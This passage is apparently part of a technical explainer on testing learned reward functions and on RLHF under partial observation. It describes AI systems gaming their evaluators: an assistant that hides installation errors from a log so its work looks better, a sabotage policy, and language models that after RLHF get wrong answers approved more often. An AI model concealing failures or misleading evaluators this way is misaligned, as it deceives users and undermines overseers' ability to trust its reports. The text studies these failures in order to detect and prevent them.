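P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the second. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.9 means that the two rankings order 5% of the pairs differently.

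The paper's example is a self-driving car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The four options, including the gamble, form six pairs, and the reward function ranks five of them as most people would. The coefficient is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

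One of the two rankings can come from a person, so that no reference reward is needed. In simulations, researchers take that ranking from the reference reward instead. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, scored five learning methods this way on three simulated bodies. Their own method scored highest for a walker (0.72) and a humanoid (0.63), but for a cheetah it scored 0.60, while an older method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88.

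Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, applied the coefficient to simulated pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with 500 trajectories per task. They chose it because training agents on these tasks takes a lot of computation and finding an optimal policy is infeasible. In one insulin task, a reward function that a language model wrote from a realistic description of the goals scored 0.27 on average. The reward function that their method learned from the same model's preferences between imagined trajectories scored 0.85. In one of the traffic tasks, the learned reward function scored close to 0, no better than a random ranking.

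A high coefficient doesn't bound regret. Suppose a learned reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are wrong and the coefficient is 0.992, but an agent trained on this reward will aim for the worst trajectory. The coefficient also depends on which trajectories are ranked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took theirs from agents that were learning the reference reward, and such agents may never produce the behaviour that a flawed learned reward would encourage. EPIC missed the flaw in Mirage for a similar reason.

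It is also unclear how many trajectories a tester needs. In a small grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used a racing game and up to 400 preferences, reports that the coefficient did not predict which trained agents people would prefer until the dataset was large enough. It also notes that nobody has proved the link between a high coefficient and a preferred agent.

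The coefficient ignores potential shaping only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair, so two equivalent rewards can get different scores.

### From simulation to people

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes distance measures as particularly suitable when a dataset contains the true rewards, which is rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest two approaches for when the true reward is unavailable. One is to learn a substitute for it from a very large human dataset. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true one is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε, but the choice of ε has to be justified. The other is to learn rewards by several methods and put more trust in those that agree. Agreement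 is weak evidence when observation is partial, because methods that all learn from the same camera can make the same mistake.

Artificial evaluators may also give better results than people would. In the maze, the reward fitted to artificial comparisons trained agents almost as well as the reference did. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) fitted rewards to the ratings of six or seven people, converted into thousands of comparisons per person. On a hopping robot, agents trained on these rewards averaged a return of about 1,000, whether the fit used the standard method or a new one that maximises a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the built-in reward averaged 2,540. Because the tasks differ from the maze, this gap can't be attributed solely to using people instead of programs. Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the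 built-in reward with human comparisons, but they collected the comparisons while the agent was learning, whereas Muslimani and colleagues used a fixed set of ratings.

A simulated evaluator that sees everything cannot reveal the damage from partial observation, whatever the choice model. Suppose the kitchen robot can deliver a plate, break it or leave it on the table, with true rewards of 1, −5 and 0. If the simulated evaluator sees the whole kitchen, a good learning method can learn exactly these values, and the STARC distance is 0. If the evaluator sees only the table and assumes that every missing plate arrived safely, the same method learns 1, 1 and 0. The distance is then 0.82, which is larger than for an unrelated reward. A relevant test therefore has to limit the simulated evaluator to what real evaluators will see and give it a realistic model of their beliefs about the rest.

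## Checking whether evaluators rewarded appearances

When the simulated evaluator saw only the kitchen table, the learning method reproduced the evaluator's judgements exactly but still learned that a broken plate is as good as a delivered one. Ordinary reward learning recovers how good events look to evaluators, and training on such a reward favours anything that makes the work look better, even if it makes the work worse. A tester can check for this by comparing how good a sample of the agent's work looks to evaluators with how good it is.

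### How good events look

In Lang and colleagues' software assistant example, the user sees only a log. The numbers here are simplified. A clean install is worth 5 points to the user. A visible error is worth 0, because the user notices it and can try something else. A silent failure, where the assistant diverts the error message from the log, is worth −10, because the user goes on to rely on a program that doesn't work.

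Clean installs and silent failures both leave an empty log. When the user sees an empty log, they believe there is an 80% chance of a clean install and a 20% chance of a silent failure, so the log looks worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2 points to them.

Lang and colleagues call this the observation return:

observation return = average true return over everything the evaluator believes may have happened, given what they saw

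The observation return is 2 for a clean install, 2 for a silent failure and 0 for a visible error. If the learning algorithm assumes that the user saw everything, then with unlimited comparisons it learns the observation return, up to a constant, instead of the true return. Lang and colleagues prove this for deterministic observations, where the same events always produce the same view. A camera with a fixed blind spot meets this condition, but a log that loses lines at random does not.

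Suppose that half of all installations run into an error. An honest policy leaves the error message in the log, and a hiding policy diverts it. The apparent value of a policy is its average observation return, and its true value is its average true return.

| Policy | Apparent value | True value | Average overestimation error | Average underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
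| Hiding | 2 | −2.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The overestimation error is the amount by which the observation return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. A silent failure looks worth 2 but is worth −10, an error of 12, and it happens in half of the hiding policy's runs, so the average is 6. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the observation return, or zero if it doesn't. Under both policies, half of the runs are clean installs that look worth 2 but are worth 5, an error of 3, so the average is 1.5.

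Training on the learned reward leads to the hiding policy, because 2 is more than 1. If these are the only two policies, the user's regret is 5.

The result depends on what the user believes. If the user thinks that a share p of empty logs conceal a failure, they value an empty log at 5 − 15p, and the assistant benefits from hiding errors as long as p is below one third. The real share under the hiding policy is one half, and a user who knew this would value an empty log at −2.5, the policy's true value. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true value always agree if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, but they consider these conditions unrealistic. They also ran simulations with an artificial evaluator, varying its belief and the penalty for hiding errors. The assistant switched from hiding to ordinary logging exactly where their formula predicted.

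Making users more suspicious does not always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues construct a small example in which no way of answering comparisons leads to the best policy, and the installations have the same structure. A reward that depends only on the log can favour empty logs, favour error messages or treat them equally. The policy with the highest reward hides every error if empty logs are favoured, and causes an error every time if error messages are. The honest policy produces both empty logs and error messages, so it can never be the only policy with the highest reward.

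### Two ways to look better

The hiding policy shows what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. A policy has this property if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy. Compared to honesty, hiding raises the overestimation error from 0 to 6 and the apparent value from 1 to 2. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. The agent also doesn't have to be responsible for what it hides, because a policy can gain apparent value by hiding bad luck.

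A policy can also look better by giving up too much true value to correct an unfairly low impression. Suppose the assistant can't hide errors but can print a long log that confirms each clean install. The user dislikes scrolling through the log, so a clean install is now worth 4 instead of 5, but it no longer looks like a possible failure. This policy's apparent value and true value are both 2. The honest policy has an apparent value of 1 and a true value of 2.5, so the policy that prints the log looks better but is worse. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means that the average underestimation error and the true value are both lower than under the reference policy. Here the underestimation error falls from 1.5 to 0.

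Their main theorem assumes deterministic observations, unlimited comparisons, and evaluators whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to observation returns. Suppose one policy has the highest apparent value but not the highest true value, and another has the highest true value but not the highest apparent value. The first policy, which ordinary RLHF would select, must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

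The proof is short. For any course of events, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals the observation return minus the true return. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent value − true value.

Switching from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so apparent value minus true value increases. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have risen or underestimation must have fallen. If overestimation has risen, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its apparent value is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, it shows overjustification, because its true value is also lower. In the installation example, the difference rises from −1.5 for the honest policy to 4.5 for the hiding policy, and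 the whole increase of 6 comes from overestimation.

The proof needs deterministic observations only to ensure that RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues add that the same problems arise in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

### A full-information audit

A tester can estimate the quantities in the table from a sample of real runs. The following audit combines Lang and colleagues' definitions with the kind of measurements experimenters have made on people. It is not an established protocol.

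1. Choose a baseline, such as the agent before it was trained on the learned reward, and run it and the trained agent on the same randomly chosen tasks.
2. Ask evaluators to score each run from the view that the original evaluators had. The average for each agent estimates its apparent value.
3. Ask other people to score the same runs with full information, for example by starting the installed program. The average estimates the true value.
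4. Score all the runs with the learned reward as well.

Evaluators should not know which agent produced a run. No one should be in both groups, because someone who has seen that an installation failed can no longer judge its log as an ordinary user would.

If the trained agent has a higher apparent value than the baseline but a lower true value, the evaluators rewarded appearances. The agent's regret is at least as large as the drop in true value, because the best available policy is at least as good as the baseline. In the installation example the drop is 5, so the learned reward is suboptimal for any tolerance below 5. Beating the baseline proves less, because the agent may still be far worse than the best policy.

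Detecting a loss this large doesn't take many runs. With 100 independent runs of each policy, the estimated difference in true value has a standard error of about 0.8. Rare failures are harder to find. If one run in 200 fails silently, a random sample of 100 runs will include no such failure 61% of the time.

If evaluators only compare runs instead of scoring them, you can't tell from their answers how much they overestimated a particular run, because comparisons determine returns only up to a constant. The changes from the baseline to the trained agent are still meaningful, as long as both groups' answers are on the same scale.

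Measuring the gap between apparent and true value can't replace comparing true values. Lang and colleagues show that an agent can have high regret even though its work is better than it looks. Suppose actions A and B look identical and are worth 10 and −100, while C and D look identical and are worth 5 and 3. An evaluator who thinks the two actions in each pair are equally likely values A at −45 and C at 4. If D sometimes turns into B by accident, the learned reward favours C. The evaluator underestimates C by 1 point, so C isn't deceptive, but choosing it instead of A loses 5 points. An action that looks better than it is can also still be the best one available.

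### Telling a bad view from a bad fit

The audit includes the learned reward's scores because a trained agent can do badly even if the evaluators saw everything. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) with a simulated robot that spoon-feeds a person. An artificial evaluator used a built-in reward to make 52,326 comparisons, and in the first experiment the learner had access to every feature that the built-in reward depended on. The learned reward correctly predicted 97.6% of the comparisons in a separate test set.

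The robot trained on the learned reward nevertheless succeeded only 60% of the time, while a robot trained on the built-in reward succeeded 99% of the time. The learned reward gave the first robot a score of 277 and the second 124, while the built-in reward gave them −27 and 129. Since the learned reward scored the worse robot higher, the fault was in the reward and not in the training that followed. In most of the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore gave higher scores for moving further in that direction, and the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

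Anyone watching this robot would see the problem, so its apparent value and true value would both be low, and only the learned reward would be high. The remedy is to collect comparisons that include the new behaviour. If the learned reward and the apparent value are both high and only the true value is low, more comparisons from the same view will not help, and the evaluators need to see more.

In further experiments, Tien and colleagues hid reward-relevant features from the learner but not from the artificial evaluator, whose judgements still depended on them. They found that this can also make the learned reward worse. The audit can distinguish this problem from the one with the installation log in the same way, by checking whether ordinary evaluators notice that the result is bad.

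### Evidence from people and language models

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured apparent and true value with human evaluators on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five people evaluated the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each output.

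For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two learned rewards. One came from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they used whether the program passed the two easiest tests as a simple substitute for human approval.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
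|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval is the apparent value, and correctness is the true value. Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in how often it was wrong cannot explain the increase. The evaluators did not put in less effort either. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

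Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the task's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of those tests but usually failed the evaluators' first test. An audit limited to what evaluators ordinarily see would therefore have recorded an improvement. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who looks through a few examples may be misled in the same way.

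Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. They estimate that nearly nine out of ten shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. So neither the language model nor the reward models could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, which left persuasiveness as the main thing to learn.

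Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70% instead of stagnating. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate judges who have no time to check a long text, and that shortening inputs is common in practice.

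The dispute is only partly settled, because Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original measurements still show that evaluators approved more wrong outputs from these particular models, which were small and are now old. Those measurements are weak evidence of how often standard training has this effect. The critique also gives testers a reason to check, before the audit, whether the agent and the reward model have enough information to do the task properly.

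### What evaluators believe about the agent

How good a run looks to evaluators depends on their beliefs as well as on what they see, and their beliefs can change while what they see stays the same. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs about how capable an agent is. If a car drives fast along a cliff without incident, an evaluator who trusts the driver may prefer this to a slower route inland, while one who expects mistakes later on may prefer the slower route.

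To test this, Dandekar and colleagues showed participants 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the videos showed legal driving, but in each pair one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, a second had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither. After removing participants who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, they had 46 people in each.

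Those who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means the groups do not overlap. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence, so the size of the effect may not hold for evaluators in general.

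In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues then varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the evaluator assumed it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, comparisons from an evaluator who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 if the evaluator assumed no random moves. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, comparisons from an evaluator who assumed no random moves led to a return of 3.11, against 1.47 from one who knew the true rate.

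They also prove a limit on the harm. If the evaluator's estimate of the long-run value of one action in one state is off by δ from what it would be under the ideal belief, the resulting policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.2 leads to a loss of at most 2 points. The proof assumes single-step comparisons, noiseless answers and an agent that can learn a separate action for every state.

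These experiments affect how to run the audit, although they do not measure deceptive inflation because they concern what an agent might do rather than events that a camera or log conceals. The people who judge from the ordinary view should get the same instructions and background as the original evaluators. If they have just read a report about the assistant hiding errors, they may raise their estimate of silent failures from 20% to 50%, and the audit will record an apparent value of −2.5 where the original evaluators would have given 2. For new feedback, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative examples of the agent's current behaviour, but caution that a misleading selection could steer the answers.

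### When full information is unavailable

Wen and colleagues could calculate true values because three to five people without a time limit had already determined the correct answer to each question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. Many real tasks have no such answers. Perhaps no one can check every source behind a long research summary, or wait years to find out whether a piece of advice was good.

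Ten experts who study the empty log for an hour still can't distinguish a clean install from a silent failure, and a better but incomplete view helps only partly. Suppose the auditors can detect half of the silent failures and count the rest as clean installs. They will estimate the hiding policy's true value as 1.25 instead of −2.5. The honest policy still scores higher, at 2.5, but the measured loss is 1.25 instead of 5. With a tolerance of 2, a suboptimal reward would pass the audit. Anything that neither group of evaluators can see has no effect on the comparison.

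Automatic detection is not yet a reliable substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe separated good from bad programs almost perfectly (99.3%, where 50% is chance) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the agent about what they cannot see, but how to get reliable answers remains unsolved.

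They also suggest combining a small number of judgements made with full observation, which are hard to get, with many easier ones made from the ordinary view. This requires that full information be obtainable for at least some cases. When it isn't, a tester can model what evaluators believe about the events they did not see and use that model to correct the learned reward, though some differences between rewards can remain hidden even if the model is right.

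## Finding the rewards that feedback cannot tell apart

In the installation example, training went wrong partly because the algorithm assumed that the user saw everything. Engineers can correct that assumption. If the user takes an empty log to mean an 80% chance of a clean install and a 20% chance of a silent failure, the algorithm can treat the user's feedback as a judgement of that mixture rather than of what really happened. Lang and colleagues work out how much an algorithm could learn this way from unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the user's beliefs. Sometimes it could learn enough to find the best policy. In other cases, very different reward functions fit the feedback equally well, and more feedback of the same kind would not help to distinguish them.

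### What the comparisons fix

The true returns are 5 for a clean install, −10 for a silent failure and 0 for a visible error. The user sees only an empty log, which looks worth 2 to them, or an error message, which is worth 0. Comparisons reveal only the difference of 2, because there are no other views to compare.

An algorithm that knows the user's beliefs can therefore conclude that

0.8 × (clean install) + 0.2 × (silent failure) − (visible error) = 2.

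Adding a constant to all returns doesn't change any comparison, so the algorithm can set the value of a visible error to 0. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, which has infinitely many solutions. The table shows three of them, with the expected return that each gives to three policies. As before, half of all installations run into an error. The sabotage policy causes an error every time and diverts the error message.

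| Clean install | Silent failure | Visible error | Empty log looks worth | Honest policy | Hiding policy | Sabotage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

The first row is the true return. The second is the observation return, which ordinary RLHF learns, so modelling the user's beliefs correctly does not rule out the original mistake. The third row makes a silent failure the best outcome. An agent trained on it would sabotage every installation, and the user's regret would be 2.5 − (−10) = 12.5. Lang and colleagues construct an example in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

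### The ambiguity theorem

To find all the solutions in larger problems, Lang and colleagues write the beliefs as a matrix B. It has one row for each view and one column for each course of events:

| | Clean install | Silent failure | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Error message | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying B by the list of returns G = (5, −10, 0) gives BG = (2, 0), which is how much each view looks worth. The kernel of B, written ker B, is the set of all changes to the returns that B turns into zeros. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, −4, 0), because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. If a clean install gains 1 point and a silent failure loses 4, an empty log still looks worth the same. Subtracting this change from the true returns three times gives the second row of the earlier table, and subtracting it four times gives the third.

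The theorem also uses a matrix Γ, which converts rewards into returns by adding up the discounted rewards along each course of events. Its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that reward functions can produce. There are usually far more courses of events than states, so a reward function cannot give each one an arbitrary return. In the installation example it can, because each outcome has its own final state.

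Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ leads to the same choice probabilities as the true one, in every possible comparison, exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in both ker B and im Γ, and c is a constant.

They call this overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited feedback determines all returns up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

The logistic function gives a different probability for every difference in value, so if G̃ and G produce equal choice probabilities, any two views differ in value by the same amount under both. B(G̃ − G) is therefore the same number c for every view. Each row of B adds up to 1, so B leaves a constant unchanged, and G̃ − G − c must be in the kernel. It is also in the image, because a constant reward in every state produces a constant return when all courses of events are equally long. Conversely, adding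 a change from the kernel does not affect the value of any view, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

Comparisons cannot detect potential shaping either, but it is harmless because it changes all returns by the same constant under the usual technical assumptions. By contrast, changing (5, −10, 0) to (1, 6, 0) reverses the order of the policies. A tester should therefore look for differences in returns, because many differences in rewards are harmless.

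### When the ambiguity disappears

If the course of events fully determines what is observed, and two different courses of events look identical, then B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel contains nonzero changes. The ambiguity is still zero if no reward function can produce any of those changes.

In Lang and colleagues' second software example, an assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation prints nothing by default, so if the log shows only that Python was installed, the assistant may have installed NumPy too or stopped early. Suppose Python is worth 1 point, NumPy another 5, and a failed attempt at NumPy −1. A user who thinks there is a 90% chance that NumPy was installed would value this log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 points.

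On its own, this is again one equation with two unknowns. But the rewards for the separate stages add up, so other recordings reveal what stopping early is worth:

Python only = (Python, then a failed NumPy) + (nothing installed) − (failed NumPy without Python) = 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1.

The user can recognise all three cases on the right from their logs. The value of a successful NumPy installation is then (5.5 − 0.1 × 1) / 0.9 = 6, and no ambiguity remains. This assumes that rewards add up. If a failed attempt bothered the user more when Python already worked, the subtraction would give the wrong answer.

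Ambiguity can also disappear if the user's trust in an empty log varies. Suppose the assistant installs programs on new and old computers, and the outcomes are worth the same on both. The user thinks an empty log means an 80% chance of a clean install on a new computer, as before, but only a 20% chance on an old one. To the user, an empty log then looks worth 2 on a new computer and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7 on an old one. This gives two equations for the two unknown outcome values, and their only solution is 5 and −10.

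Noisy observations can reveal more than reliable ones that always miss the same thing. Lang and colleagues show that no ambiguity remains if there are as many possible observations as courses of events, the matrix of observation probabilities is invertible, and the evaluator applies Bayes' rule with a prior that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. This is true even if the algorithm doesn't know what the evaluator saw each time.

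Invertibility requires more than a different distribution of observations for each state. In one of the paper's examples, three states produce three possible observations with probabilities (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (3/8, 3/8, 1/4). Anyone who could observe the same state enough times would learn which one it was. But the third list is the average of the first two, so the matrix isn't invertible and comparisons leave some returns undetermined.

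### Learning with a modelled evaluator

Building B into the learning algorithm takes only a small change. Training still maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, but it calculates each probability from how valuable the views look instead of from the returns themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that the theorem allows.

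They tested this with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs the algorithm knew exactly. One task was the Python and NumPy installation. The other was to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, with the option of suppressing error messages. The algorithm received the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of event sequences, so there was no sampling error. In each setting, all ten training runs led to the same policy.

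| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief if the log doesn't mention the second program | Ordinary RLHF | With modelled beliefs | Is the second policy optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors | No |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Tries to install CUDA | Stops after the drivers | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Stops after Python | Installs quietly | Yes |
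| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with a long log | Installs quietly | Yes |

Ordinary RLHF did not find the optimal policy in any of the four settings, while modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to it in three. The theorem explains the results in the two NumPy settings, because no ambiguity remains there. Some ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second CUDA setting to luck.

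In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the user considers both outcomes equally good. Suppose each is worth 10 and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. The feedback then determines only their average value, so an algorithm could assign 20 to success with suppression and 0 to success without it. An agent trained on these values would suppress errors every time. This harms the user, even though the two successful outcomes are equally good, because suppression also hides the errors when the installation fails.

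These experiments are a proof of concept on tasks with a few states. They do not show how well the method would work with real people, whose beliefs nobody knows exactly.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns, provided that the ambiguity is zero. Suppose an algorithm uses B + Δ instead of the true B, where the size of the error Δ is at most ρ. (The size of a matrix here is the most that it can lengthen a vector of length one.) The algorithm picks the return function G̃ whose apparent values under the assumed beliefs are closest to the real ones. If ρ is small enough, then

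‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × Q.

Q depends on B but not on the error. Q is large when some change in the returns barely affects any view, and the permitted size of ρ is then smaller.

The new and old computers illustrate both parts of the result. The table shows what an algorithm infers if it is right about new computers, where the user expects 80% clean installs, but wrong about old ones.

| User's belief in a clean install, old computer | Belief the algorithm assumes | Inferred value of a clean install | Inferred value of a silent failure |
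|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5.3 | −11.1 |
| 70% | 75% | 8 | −22 |
| 70% | 85% | −4 | 26 |

The first two rows have the same error of five percentage points, but the error does far more damage when the user trusts both kinds of computer about equally. In the third row, the error is too large for the theorem to apply. The algorithm assumes that the user trusts old computers more than new ones, but the feedback shows that empty logs look worse to the user on old computers than on new ones. The algorithm can fit this feedback under that assumption only by making silent failures desirable.

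Bounding the error in the learned returns also bounds regret. If no return is off by more than e, then no policy's expected return is off by more than e, so the policy that is best under the learned returns loses at most 2e in true expected return. In the first row, the largest error is about 1.1, so the regret is at most about 2.2. The actual regret is 0 because the honest policy still ranks first under the learned returns.

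The beliefs and the reward cannot both be learned from the same comparisons. In the original example, a user who is certain that every empty log means a clean install, and who values a clean install at 2, would make exactly the same choices as the real user. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Skalse and Abate, showed more generally that if an algorithm learns both how people choose and what they want from the same data, and favours simple explanations, some degenerate solutions will always fit. Evidence about beliefs therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as asking evaluators how often they think an empty log hides a failure.

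### A model broad enough to include the true one

Even a well-informed tester may struggle to write down B, because it needs a probability for every possible course of events and people do not think in such detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people judge by features, such as whether the program works. Each course of events has each feature to some degree. The return is the sum, over all features, of that degree times how much the person values the feature. When people see only part of what happened, they use the degree to which they believe each feature is present.

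The ambiguity has the same structure as before. It consists of the changes to the returns that come from changing the feature values without affecting how any view looks. Lang and Forré call a model complete if the only such change is zero. This is guaranteed if the true features of every course of events are a weighted sum of the features people believe they see in the views.

Suppose the assistant can print long logs, which cost the user 1 point to read. The user judges four views by three features:

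| View | Working program | Unreported error | Long log | Looks worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty log | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| Long log confirming a clean install | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Long log ending in an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short error message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the third row from the second leaves the features of a clean install with an empty log, so a clean install is worth 4 − (−1) = 5. Subtracting four times a clean install from five times the first row leaves only an unreported error, which is worth 5 × 2 − 4 × 5 = −10. The model is complete, and showing evaluators some long logs removes the ambiguity, even though the user would rather not read them. However, the calculation multiplies any error in the measured value of an empty log by five.

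In practice, the tester does not know exactly which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore introduce belief model covering. A model covers the true one if it can reproduce both the true returns and the resulting feedback for every set of values that the true model allows. A covering model may contain features that the evaluator doesn't use. If a covering model is also complete, the algorithm can use it in place of the true model and still infer the correct returns.

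A broader model is more likely to cover the true one but less likely to be complete. Suppose a tester gives separate values to reading a long confirmation and reading a long error log, in case the user minds one more than the other. This model covers the true one, because the two values can be equal. But subtracting one row from the other no longer isolates a clean install. The feedback now also fits values of 1 for a clean install, 6 for a silent failure and 3 for reading a long confirmation, so the dangerous solution is possible again.

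A model can also be too narrow. If the tester leaves out unreported errors, the empty log implies that a working program is worth 2 / 0.8 = 2.5, while the long logs imply 5. The contradiction exposes the mistake here, but another wrong model might fit all the feedback.

Lang and Forré prove that a model covers a person's beliefs exactly when a linear formula can translate the model's features into the person's and also agrees with the person's beliefs about each view. They suggest building such models from foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, whose internal features may be rich enough for this. The idea draws on sparse autoencoders, which convert a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that a model built this way would cover a real evaluator's beliefs.

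### What uncertain decisions reveal

The old computers helped because the user was more doubtful about them, and the algorithm had a measure of the difference. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, find a similar benefit when an algorithm learns from observed decisions instead of requested comparisons. They consider yes-or-no decisions that can go wrong in two ways. For example, an emergency room doctor may treat someone who isn't having a heart attack, or fail to treat someone who is.

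The decision depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so a single number c between 0 and 1 can describe the doctor's preferences. Unnecessary treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats a patient exactly when the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the doctor treats patients with a 20% probability but not those with a 15% probability, c is above 0.15 and at most 0.2. This doctor therefore considers a missed heart attack between four and about six times as bad as unnecessary treatment.

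If every diagnosis were certain, doctors would treat the same patients whatever their values, so no one could infer c from their decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find c to within ε is proportional to 1 / (p × ε), where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. Finding c to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions if cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, and on the order of 1,000 if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common.

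These results require the algorithm to know the probability of a heart attack given what the doctor saw, and the doctor to judge that probability correctly. Laidlaw and Russell partly relax the second assumption. An algorithm can still recover c if the doctor ignores some of the information but makes the best use of the rest. If nobody knows which information the doctor ignores, recovering c also requires a smoothness condition.

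The installation log leaves ambiguity because the user is equally uncertain about every empty log, so their feedback provides only one equation. Feedback on cases with different, known probabilities provides more equations, so uncertainty is not an obstacle in itself.

### What a learning agent's behaviour reveals

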